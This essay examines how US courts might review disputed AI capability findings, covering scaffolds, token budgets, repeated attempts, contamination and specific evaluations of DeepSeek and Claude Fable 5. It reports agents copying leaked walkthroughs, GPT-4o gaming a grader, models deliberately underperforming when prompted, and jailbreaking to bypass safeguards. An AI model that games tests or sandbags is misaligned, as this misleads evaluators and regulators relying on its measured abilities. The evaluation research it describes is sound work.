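# Disputed test methods as grounds for overturning government findings on AI capabilities

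## What a capability finding is and how a court would review it

A capability finding is an official conclusion that an AI model can or cannot do a specified thing, such as break into a company's network without human help or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Agencies reach these findings by testing models, usually against a threshold, and a government may restrict a model that crosses it. The developer may respond that the test was flawed. If the restriction has legal force, the dispute can end up in court, where a judge has to decide whether a flaw in the test is reason enough to overturn the government's decision. No court has yet ruled on a dispute about how hard an evaluator tried to draw out an AI model's capabilities, so most legal conclusions on the subject rest on analogy with other technical evidence, chiefly in environmental and drug regulation.

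In a hypothetical case, an agency tests an AI model on 40 simulated break-ins and reports that it succeeded at 26. The agency's threshold is half, so it declares the model dangerous and bars its sale abroad. The developer runs the same 40 tasks on the same model, gets four successes, and says the agency's test was wrong, though both sides may have counted correctly.

### How a capability test runs

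The evaluator starts with a set of tasks that stand in for the capability of interest. Testing a model's hacking ability on a real hospital's network would be irresponsible, so the evaluator builds practice networks and hides a string of characters inside each one. If the model returns the string, it has broken into that network. The evaluator also has to choose between testing the version of the model that customers use and one without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.

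A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent that can act, the evaluator wraps it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. The scaffold runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and prompts it for the next step, until the model succeeds or its budget runs out. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean the whole effort to bring out what a model can do, including the prompts, tools, extra attempts, computing budget and sometimes further training.

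The evaluator then scores the results. This is easy when the model has to find a hidden string. A written plan for growing a virus is much harder to score, and the evaluator needs human experts or a second AI model to grade it, either of which will make mistakes. Finally, the evaluator adds up the scores and compares the total with the threshold. The threshold doesn't come from a test; somebody chose half rather than a third, presumably based on risk.

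The number of attempts is enough to explain the gap between 26 and four. Suppose each try at any task has an independent one-in-ten chance of success. A developer who allows one try per task should expect four successes in forty. The agency allowed ten tries and counted a task as solved if any of them worked. The chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance on a single try. With *p* at 0.1 and *k* at 10, this is about 0.65, or an expected 26 of the forty tasks.

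Forty tasks is also a small sample. A score of 65% on forty tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 80%. The lower end is almost exactly at the threshold, so an agency with these results has only barely shown that the model exceeds it.

### The four objections

A finding can be challenged for over-elicitation or under-elicitation. Over-elicitation means testing under conditions that no relevant user would meet, which makes the finding too high for the risk in question. A developer facing a restriction will usually allege this, pointing to the ten tries or to a computing budget that no criminal has. Under-elicitation means drawing out less than the model can do, which makes the finding too low. It matters most when a government clears a model, but a developer can have reason to allege it too. For example, the Center for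 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's testing office, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek and concluded that it underperformed in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. A company contesting that kind of finding would allege under-elicitation.

The objection to the scaffold is that this software around the model determined the result. If the agency's programmers wrote out the stages of an attack and left the model to supply only the details, some of the 26 successes are due to the programmers. A bad scaffold can also make a capable model fail, for instance by cutting off a command's output just before the line the model needed.

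Contamination means that the model encountered test questions or answers in its training data or found them through a search during the test. The score then reflects recall or lookup instead of the problem-solving the agency meant to measure.

The remaining objection, that nobody can get the result again, covers two different failures. Reproducibility is getting the same result from the same model, tasks and code. When that fails, something in the test is broken, or chance played a large part, since AI models often answer differently from one run to the next. Replication is a different team reaching the same conclusion with its own set-up. A failure to replicate may mean only that the two teams tested different things. In the invented case, the developer's failure to replicate the agency's finding proves very little, because one team allowed ten tries and the other allowed one.

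### Errors of measurement and disagreements about conditions

Some of these complaints allege that the number is wrong, for example because the scoring program counted failures as successes, the answers had leaked, or the agency tested last month's version. These are factual disputes, and a careful re-run can often settle them. Other complaints are that the number, even if correct, doesn't bear on the risk. For example, whether the test should allow ten tries depends on whether a real attacker could fail and start again unnoticed, or would set off an alarm on the first failure, and more testing of the model will not settle that.

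Safeguards are a current example of how a developer and the government can disagree about which conditions a test should reflect. Nextgov/FCW reported that, under agreements made in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI studies models with reduced or removed safeguards to understand what they can do without them. A developer can fairly say that no customer uses the model in that state. The agency can reply that users find ways around safeguards and that thieves who steal a model can strip them out.

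The line does not always fall neatly between the objections, because what counts as an error in a finding depends a good deal on the finding's exact wording. For example, a model might search the web during a test and find published instructions for the break-in. The search has spoiled the measurement if the agency found that the model discovers new security flaws, but if the agency found that the model can break into networks, the search is arguably part of the capability, since attackers can use the web too.

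Environmental law has long dealt with the same mixture. In *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* (2003), McGarity and Wagner reviewed thirty years of lawsuits against the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over its predictive models, the sets of equations and assumptions that an agency uses to estimate what it cannot observe directly. A predictive model uses assumed relationships to turn data, such as river flow and nitrogen levels, into a forecast, such as the risk of fish kills. Because good data are lacking, many of these relationships rest on untested theory or on policy, such as a decision to err on the side of caution about carcinogens. Litigants attack both the data and the assumptions. A capability test is built in much the same way, since it depends on assumptions about attackers, budgets and safeguards to get from a count of successes to a conclusion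 about danger.

### Who makes capability findings in the United States

CAISI is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement institute inside the Commerce Department. It was still called CAISI during the disputes of summer 2026, but the administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job includes making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems.

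CAISI's position is weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the office has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to it. Transformer also reported that the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments in June. NIST nonetheless lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, so the halt either came late in the month or did not cover Chinese models. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the office receives $10 million a year and has no permanent leader, and two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that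 three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber directors.

Judges defer to agencies largely because agencies have expertise, so a developer could point to these arrangements and argue that the experts did not make the decision. But the closer a decision moves to the president personally, the harder it becomes to review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute under which most challenges of this kind proceed. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the APA.

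A capability finding can also come from the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave a group of departments sixty days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director and other officials. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to thirty days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

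All of this is voluntary. Section 3 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and under section 5 the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. The White House finalized the framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

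In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body able to catch errors. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centers as independent assessors and leaving the final decision with the agencies. The criticism seems right about catching errors. If a scaffold cuts off long outputs, that is the sort of fault the team that wrote it will miss.

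### When a finding can reach a court

Unless a particular statute provides otherwise, courts review only "final agency action", so a developer cannot sue over a test result merely because it is wrong and embarrassing. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a final action is one that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. McGarity and Wagner explain that when the EPA uses a predictive model to write a rule or decide on a permit, a challenger can attack the model once the rule or permit is final. Courts have traditionally not reviewed purely internal uses, such as setting priorities.

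It is harder to say whether a court would review a finding that an agency has only published, and the leading case went against the challengers. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002), the tobacco industry sued over the EPA's risk assessment of second-hand smoke. Congress had given the EPA no power to regulate indoor air. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit accepted that the assessment was final but found that it had no direct legal consequences, because any smoking bans that cities or other agencies went on to adopt would be their own independent decisions. The court wrote that such statements are "properly challenged through the political process and not the courts".

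By analogy, a CAISI report that a model passed a threshold is probably not reviewable on its own, and neither is a designation as a "covered frontier model" while its only effect is an invitation to share the model early. That could change if another agency began to restrict designated models routinely, because an action can be final when it makes legal consequences highly likely. Otherwise, the developer has to wait for a legally binding decision based on the finding, such as the export controls the Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026.

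### Arbitrary-and-capricious review

Once a decision is reviewable, the usual test is whether it was "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means that the agency's reasoning or explanation was unreasonable. (Some statutes require "substantial evidence" instead, which some courts treat as stricter.) The standard account comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal car-safety agency had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, reasoning that drivers would detach the belts. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary, in part because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. The Court said that an agency fails the test if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", gave an explanation that runs counter to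 the evidence before it, or reached a result too implausible to be explained by a difference in view or by agency expertise.

Leaked answers or a broken scoring program would best fit the third of those grounds, provided the agency had evidence of the fault when it made its finding. An objection to the test conditions fits the second. If the agency never considered whether real attackers get ten tries, it has arguably missed an important aspect of the problem. It is fairly safe if it considered the question and gave a sensible reason for choosing ten. A developer who wins will want vacatur, an order cancelling the decision. The court may prefer remand without vacatur, which leaves the decision in force while the agency fixes it.

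The Court decided *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) in the same month as *State Farm*, and agencies have cited it ever since. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment, although nobody could know this. The Court upheld the assumption, noting that the Commission had been open about the uncertainty and had overestimated other releases from the fuel cycle. It said that when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, as opposed to simple findings of fact, a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

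It is uncertain how much of that deference a capability finding would receive. The finding combines a simple fact, that the model solved 26 of 40 tasks, with a prediction very near the frontier of science, that criminals with the model would break into real networks. If courts deferred more to the prediction than to the fact, a developer would have a better chance challenging the count than the prediction.

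Recent decisions defer even more to agencies. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Federal Communications Commission had relaxed its limits on media ownership, predicting little harm to ownership by women and minorities. It admitted that its data had gaps, and it had asked the public for better data but received little of use. The Court unanimously upheld the change and said that the APA puts agencies under no general duty to conduct or commission their own studies. A developer that withholds better test results may therefore find it harder to overturn a finding by pointing to gaps in the agency's data.

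*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned whether the agency that approved a railway in Utah should have studied the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Court said no, and repeated the language of *Baltimore Gas* on predictive and scientific judgments. The case arose under an environmental statute that only requires agencies to study and report, so a court might review a finding that directly supports a ban more strictly. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but did not change how courts review findings of fact.

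Agencies can still lose. McGarity and Wagner found that when challenges to EPA predictive models succeeded, the agency had almost always replied vaguely to plausible, well-documented criticism. They also found that courts give little deference once a challenger has shown that a predictive model fails for a particular industry, activity or place. When the two sides only present experts who disagree, the agency normally wins.

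Criticism of a test has to reach the agency before it decides, because a court normally reviews the decision on the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had before it at the time. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Supreme Court refused to let a trial court build a new record of its own. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court can uphold a decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot defend a bad test with a better argument devised for trial. In the invented case, the run that produced four successes out of forty helps the developer considerably if it reached the agency before the ban. If the developer ran it afterwards, the judge will probably never consider it.

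## Experiments on how elicitation and scaffolds change the result

In the invented case, the number of attempts explained the whole gap between 26 successes and four. Real tests differ in more ways, and since 2025 several teams have measured how much each difference changes scores. The effects range from no change to nearly double the score, so a developer who objects to a test's set-up needs evidence of its effect on the particular model and tasks tested.

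### One model in several scaffolds

The largest scaffold effect comes from CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which an agent receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper, gets the code running and answers questions about the results. Researchers at Princeton run it as part of their Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In late 2025 they tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and it scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming work, and it scored 78%. Correcting some grading errors raised that to 95%, and the Princeton team announced the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Before the corrections, four Claude models compared as follows:

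| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 solved 19 of the 45 tasks with CORE-Agent and 35 with Claude Code, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Opus 4.1 solved only four fewer tasks with Claude Code, which could be chance because the team ran each combination of model and scaffold once. Extra spending doesn't explain Opus 4.5's improvement, since the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page lists the Claude Code run at $87 and the CORE-Agent run at $169.

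With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 looked no better than its predecessor, but with Claude Code it solved nearly twice as many tasks. The team is unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. Either explanation would weaken an agency's claim that testing every model in the same scaffold makes the comparison fair.

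Most scaffold effects are smaller. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Scaffolds written for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in another. On the three benchmarks whose logs the team analyzed, agents had run into obstacles such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. A developer alleging under-elicitation would want to see those logs, because a failure caused by a crashed browser is weak evidence of what the model can do.

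It is much harder to tell how many of an agency's 26 successes were due to the scaffold. The leaderboard has since grown to 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model and scaffold are missing because the runs are expensive. The model's contribution can therefore be only partly separated from the scaffold's. A developer who wants this objection to succeed will probably have to run the same model on the same tasks in a different scaffold.

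Scaffolds can also make almost no difference. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, once directly and once in each of three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers. These benchmarks measure traits such as bias and flattery, not dangerous capability. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into pieces, passes them to separate copies of the model and merges the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, largely because it usually dropped the answer choices when it split up multiple-choice questions. On matched questions, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended answers changed most of the scores by 5 to 20 points.

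That average of 7.3 points combines large increases and decreases. On the flattery questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. A general study of scaffolds is therefore poor evidence about any one model, whichever party relies on it. The contrast with CORE-Bench is probably due to the tasks. An agent needs tools to install a scientist's software, and their quality matters a great deal, whereas a model can answer a question about bias without any.

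### Larger computing budgets

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's counterpart to CAISI, has done much of the recent work on computing budgets. Evaluators usually measure the budget in tokens, fragments of words a model reads and writes, and they stop the model when it has used up its budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They kept the scaffold fixed and ran every task ten times, five with feedback on whether an answer was right and five without. They also used AISI's existing data from two sets of hacking tests.

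Increasing the number of tokens from the usual 64,000 to 5 million raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, by about 12 points. FrontierMath scores rose by about as much between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but the sample had only twelve problems, so the gain amounts to between one and two extra problems. Scores hardly changed on a benchmark of medical conversations or on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, where the gain was 0.3 points between 16 million and 30 million tokens.

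That last figure depends on the starting point. AISI's summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%. One side in a dispute could truthfully tell a judge that the budget matters a lot for software tasks while the other truthfully said it hardly matters, because they would be describing different ranges of token budgets.

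Results on hacking tests, the tests governments care about most, depend strongly on the token budget. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks and found the same pattern, with no sign of a plateau.

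AISI also estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about two hours to about 14, and made the trend over the past year look about 60% steeper. The rise is too large to dismiss, but the 14-hour figure deserves some suspicion. In May 2026 AISI said that the longest task in this suite takes 12 hours, so unless it has added longer ones, the estimate lies beyond anything it tested.

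More computing doesn't help on every task, even within security. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra budget raised success on a benchmark of attacks but not reliably on one of defensive investigations, where the agent often used the extra budget for more searches after it had already missed the crucial clue. Kapoor and colleagues, testing older models, found that a higher setting for reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. That setting controls how much a model deliberates rather than how long it may keep working, so the two results are compatible. AISI and Irregular report that extra budget rarely changed results until the models released around November 2025, which could make use of it, so a 2024 study is weak support for an agency's choice of a small budget.

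### Repeated attempts

The formula from the invented case, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives the chance that a model succeeds at least once in *k* independent attempts by subtracting the chance that it fails them all from 1. If its chance of success *p* is 0.2 per attempt, it fails all ten attempts with a chance of 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so its chance of at least one success is about 0.89. That chance is about 0.49 with three attempts and 0.59 with four, so the model would meet a government threshold of 0.5 with four attempts but not with three.

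People often misapply the formula to a benchmark's average score. If a model averages 20% because it has a one-in-five chance on every task, ten attempts should solve about 89% of the tasks. If it solves a fifth of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, ten attempts still solve 20%. Real benchmarks fall in between. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a model trained for hacking competitions solved 7.7% of tasks in one attempt and 9.6% in two, while the formula predicts almost 15% for two attempts. A developer who argues that the agency's ten attempts must have inflated the score fourfold should have to show this with results for each task.

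Counting the best attempt is fair when the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked and can keep trying. Attackers breaking into a network can often tell, because success gives them access. Money seldom stops them from trying again. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At a 20% success rate, an attacker needs five attempts on average, or about $50 per success. At 1%, each success costs about $1,000.

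Counting success on any of ten attempts isn't fair when failure has consequences. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.2 chance of success, and that each failure has an even chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The attacker reaches a second attempt only by failing unnoticed, which has a chance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The chance of reaching a third is 0.16, and so on. The overall chance of success is 0.2 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …), or about one third. That is well below the 0.89 chance when failures have no consequences, and below the threshold of half.

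Counting a model as successful if any of its attempts works is also unfair when the user can't tell which one worked. Suppose a novice asks ten times for a way to grow a virus and receives eight bad protocols and two good ones. An evaluator with an answer key would count this as a success, but the novice is no better off than after asking once. Picking a protocol at random still gives a 0.2 chance of getting a good one, and testing them all takes laboratory skill that the novice lacks.

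McFadyen and colleagues measured how much that answer key raises scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 9 points when they received no feedback and 25 when the evaluator told them whether each answer was right. They consider such feedback realistic when something outside the model can check the work, as when a program either runs or fails, but less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. The novice objection can also be raised against their scoring, because even without feedback they credited a model if any of its submissions was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

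Allowing more attempts doesn't always raise a model's score. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget into ten short attempts instead of one long one, the average score rose by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam but by less than 3 on FrontierMath, where the three newest models did worse. An agency that allows ten short attempts may under-elicit a model that needs a single long attempt.

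### What published evaluations leave out

Parties to a dispute will also cite published studies of what AI can do, and many of these studies are a poor guide to current models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. It compared the best model tested in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

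The size of that gap is somewhat uncertain because the audit had to estimate most of the testing dates. Only 18.4% of the full papers state them. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a ranked model, the median gap was 3.52 points. The audit also doesn't show that any paper's conclusion would change with a better model.

Its figures on disclosure are more useful in a legal dispute. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often switch this off. Only 21.2% of full papers on such models say whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor also note that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had shown by 2024 that elicitation affected results on some agent tasks more than the model version did. A study that doesn't report its settings can't support a claim that a model is incapable of something, and it is weak support for a developer who says that the agency's score is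 inconsistent with the literature.

### Independent tests of Claude Fable 5

Sometimes the evaluator can't be sure which model answered. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, came with classifiers, smaller programs that screened each prompt for questions about hacking, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. A flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own applications, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log. Evaluators who used the programming interface got a refusal, unless they chose to have Opus 4.8 retry the prompt.

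*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes how independent testers scored Fable 5 when Opus 4.8 answered flagged questions in its place. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, kept Opus 4.8's answers, which affected about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Vals AI published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with Opus 4.8's answers included. Counting refusals as failures lowered its score to 55.56% and its rank to 94th. The same choice moved its score on Vals AI's whole index by about a fifth of a point.

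The higher GPQA figure combines results from two models, and the lower one depends on a filter's behavior as well as Fable 5's knowledge of science, so neither measures that knowledge alone. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, separated out the tasks that Fable 5 worked on by itself. The pass rate was 22.8% on those tasks and 17.6% on the tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The first rate is closer to a measurement of Fable 5, but the filter didn't flag tasks at random, so the remaining tasks are not a fair sample.

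Each of the three methods is reasonable for a different purpose. A hospital deciding whether to buy Fable 5 should care about the blended score. A government worried that someone will steal the model or get past its filter needs a score without the filter, which outsiders could not obtain. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and hacking questions, the subjects on which a government is most likely to make a finding. The lack of independent confirmation would therefore be weak grounds for a developer to dispute the government's result, because the developer's own safeguards had made confirmation impossible.

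### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek raises the opposite complaint, that an agency made a model look worse than it is. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own machines instead of using the company's online service.

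Eric Hartford, who develops open models with their safeguards removed, called the evaluation a political hit piece. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objects that outsiders cannot repeat the private benchmarks, that CAISI left out other open models, and that it conflated the risk of sending data to DeepSeek's servers with the risk of running the model locally. He also points to the political framing. The announcement does quote the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

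The objection about private benchmarks is partly valid, although keeping questions private is also the usual protection against contamination. The objection about missing models is overstated. CAISI included OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, but not Meta's Llama or the French company Mistral's models, which Hartford wanted to see. The difference between the online service and the downloaded model matters for a claim about spying but much less for a software engineering score, particularly since CAISI ran the downloaded version. The Secretary's language would embarrass the agency in court, but it doesn't change the test results.

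Hartford says little about elicitation, where CAISI is more open to criticism. In its May 2026 evaluation of a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI sensibly fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty installation. But it ran every model in the same simple scaffold, and it acknowledged that its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget.

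CAISI answers that it used the same budgets and scaffold for every model. That is a good answer if the set-up lowers every score equally, but the CORE-Bench results show that it may not. The hacking result is also weakened because CAISI tested V4 on only some of the tasks and estimated its 32% score statistically. None of this shows that DeepSeek is closer to the frontier than CAISI says. To show that, DeepSeek would have to run V4 and the American models on the same tasks, with each model in the scaffold that suits it best.

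### Which attacker, and with what budget

Evaluators argue that they have to test for the most a model can do, because people who want to misuse it will also try to get the most out of it. A run with a budget of 50 million tokens costs $10, which an ordinary criminal could afford, let alone a foreign intelligence service. AISI adds that a score is only a lower bound if performance is still rising when the budget runs out. It has also found that some models will deliberately underperform when prompted to. Failure on a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, though success on a large one does show that the task is possible.

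A successful test doesn't show who else could get the same result. The evaluator may have had an expert build the scaffold, removed the safeguards and told the model when its answers were right. A teenager with a subscription has none of those advantages. Similarly, McFadyen and colleagues distinguish results at high budgets, which indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, from results at low budgets, which indicate how accessible the capability is to everybody else. If an agency restricts a model because terrorists without training could use it, a test of what an intelligence service could do with it doesn't support the restriction.

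Developers reply that a finding should match a stated attacker, a stated budget and the product they sell. They are right about the attacker and the budget. The same model can have a hacking horizon of two hours or 14 hours depending on the budget, so a regulator can learn very little from a figure reported without one. The agency can easily fix this by publishing results across the full range of budgets and saying which part of that range corresponds to the attacker it is concerned about.

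The demand to test only the product as sold is much weaker. Anthropic could retune Fable 5's filter at any time, so a score that depends on the filter may not last. Filters offer little protection for models that anyone can download. CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. The developer's argument is strongest when the model stays on the developer's own servers behind a filter that has resisted serious attack. Even then, the agency can argue that the model might be stolen, though it should have to explain why it considers theft likely.

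Developers seldom meet this standard of precision themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A company with such a policy can still be right that the government's finding is too vague, but it will have trouble arguing that precision is normal in its industry.

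Even a precise finding goes out of date. Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolds can increase the risk from a model that hasn't changed, and AISI expects large budgets to become more accessible as token prices fall. A developer might persuade an agency that no petty criminal would spend $1,000 on a break-in, but a year later the same break-in might cost $50.

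## Contaminated tests and results that do not repeat

A success on a contaminated test may not show any ability, although people arguing about budgets and scaffolds assume that every success does. If somebody had posted a walkthrough of one of the 40 practice break-ins online, nobody could tell from the score alone whether the model broke into that network or copied the walkthrough.

### How answers reach the model

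Developers train models on vast amounts of public text and code, and public test questions end up in the training data. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. In each task, the model has to fix a real bug from an open-source project without seeing the tests that will check its fix. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 and has since stopped reporting scores on it.

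OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says one reason is that models had trained on the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the solutions and might have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check for that. The experiment shows that the models remember some tasks, but not how much this raises their scores.

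A developer can filter exact copies of test questions out of the training data and still leave in translations, paraphrases or documents that give away an answer without mentioning the question. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the instructions didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. It could have learned this from release notes, without training on the benchmark.

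Agents can also find answers during the test. In late 2025 CAISI searched the logs of its own evaluations and found several examples, which NIST published. On Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions, GPT-5 downloaded a competitor's walkthrough and searched it for text in the format of the hidden string. This worked three times for GPT-5 and once for OpenAI's older o3. Agents also found a solution that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file, so cutting off internet access would not have prevented every case.

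Some leaks matter more than others. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that only name the benchmark, pages that give helpful context about the question, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. A page with the answer lets the agent copy it, while a link that only names the benchmark may do no more than steer the agent's search.

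CAISI treats "grader gaming" as a separate problem, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. On CVE-Bench, the agent has to exploit a particular known flaw in a server. GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially built request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program counted this as a success. This success shouldn't count toward an agency's finding that the model can exploit known flaws, though it is much more relevant to a finding that the model can knock a server offline.

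### How evaluators find contamination

One way to test for contamination is to write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the model's score drops. This takes many tasks. If a model solves 26 of the agency's 40 old tasks and 20 of 40 new ones, its score falls from 65% to 50%, but the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 21 points, so chance could explain the drop. The new tasks might also be harder. Testers can check this by running an older model that finished training before either set existed, which should score about the same on both if they are equally hard.

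A date split takes less work. The evaluator compares the model's scores on tasks published before its training data ended with its scores on tasks published afterwards, and a sharp drop at that date suggests that the model memorized earlier answers. But CAISI points out that an agent with internet access can look up the answer to a task newer than the model, so a split that shows no drop rules out only contamination through training data.

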